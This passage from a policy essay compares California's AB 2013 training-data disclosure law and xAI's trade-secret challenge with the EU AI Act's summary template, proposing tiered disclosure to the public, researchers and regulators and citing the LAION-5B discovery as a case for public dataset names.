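These documents create a problem for both sides. If xAI's short summary satisfies the law, xAI has lost no secret and has little to complain about. If it doesn't, California has to explain what more it wants, and each added detail strengthens xAI's takings claim. The state's safest argument is that the law requires very little. But if it wins that way, the law could survive and still produce summaries that don't help an illustrator or a hospital.

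### Where the EU draws the line

The EU settled more of this in advance. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take due account of trade secrets. The Commission's template sets a different level of detail for each kind of source. A provider must name the main web domains it scraped, because anyone can visit a public website. For material it licensed from copyright owners, it must disclose only that it has such agreements and what type of content they cover, not the other party or the price.

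California's law is vaguer than the European approach about scraped data but, read literally, stricter about licensed data, because it requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners of the datasets" without exception. The European approach protects most of what xAI describes in its legal-data example, since a developer could keep a specially licensed collection of briefs private but would have to disclose a heavily used public website.

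European companies have property rights too, but the EU's directive on trade secrets leaves room for laws that require disclosure in the public interest. In 2020, the drug company PTC Therapeutics lost its attempt to keep an entire clinical trial report confidential. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it. California's lawyers are asking xAI for a similar explanation of harm.

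### A full file for the regulator and a summary for the public

The obvious compromise is to disclose more to some readers than to others, as the FDA does. For the CV-screening tool described earlier, the division might look like this.

| Information | Public | Approved researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources, period and places | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex and age of applicants in the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
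| What counted as a right answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact weight of each source | No | If needed | Yes |
| Filtering code | No | If needed | Yes |
| Individual applications | No | On a secure computer | On request |

The developer would mark each item it considered secret and give a reason. The regulator would decide whether to accept the claim, and the public label would show that information had been withheld. As in Oregon, officials could release a secret if the public interest was strong enough, preferably after giving the company time to object.

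Confidential filing is much easier to defend in court than a rule that requires developers to publish everything. Information shown only to a regulator can remain a trade secret, so the company keeps its property. Confidential filing also helps the government show, under *Central Hudson*, that it compels no more public speech than necessary. But xAI can also argue that AB 2013, which has no procedure for protecting secrets, goes too far because this less burdensome alternative exists.

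Developers can give selected people access to training data without publishing it. In a copyright case against OpenAI, authors' lawyers and experts got access in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. Medical researchers likewise apply to see patient-level trial data through platforms such as Yale's Open Data Access Project. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a company that controls that decision can keep out its critics.

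Companies will also label too much as trade secrets. California's separate law on the most advanced models lets developers redact trade secrets from their public safety documents. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve but accepts that it may undercut transparency. Outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text, so a regulator would have to check a sample of redactions and penalise false claims.

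Journalists would have trouble getting the unpublished parts of a file that a developer gave to a federal AI regulator. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision about supermarket data, federal agencies can refuse freedom of information requests for commercial information that a company normally keeps private and gave the government under an assurance of secrecy. The unpublished parts would usually meet that description.

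The biggest drawback of not publishing is that outsiders can't make discoveries officials would have missed. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images, linked to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 such images. Developers had already used LAION-5B to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel could check the links because LAION had published them, and people could tell which models were affected because the developers had named their source.

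A summary that listed only "publicly available images" would have prevented that second step. This is a strong reason to keep the names of major public datasets in the public column, even when nobody can yet explain how a user would use them. Hattingh compares such a dataset to an ingredient found to be toxic years after it appeared on the label.
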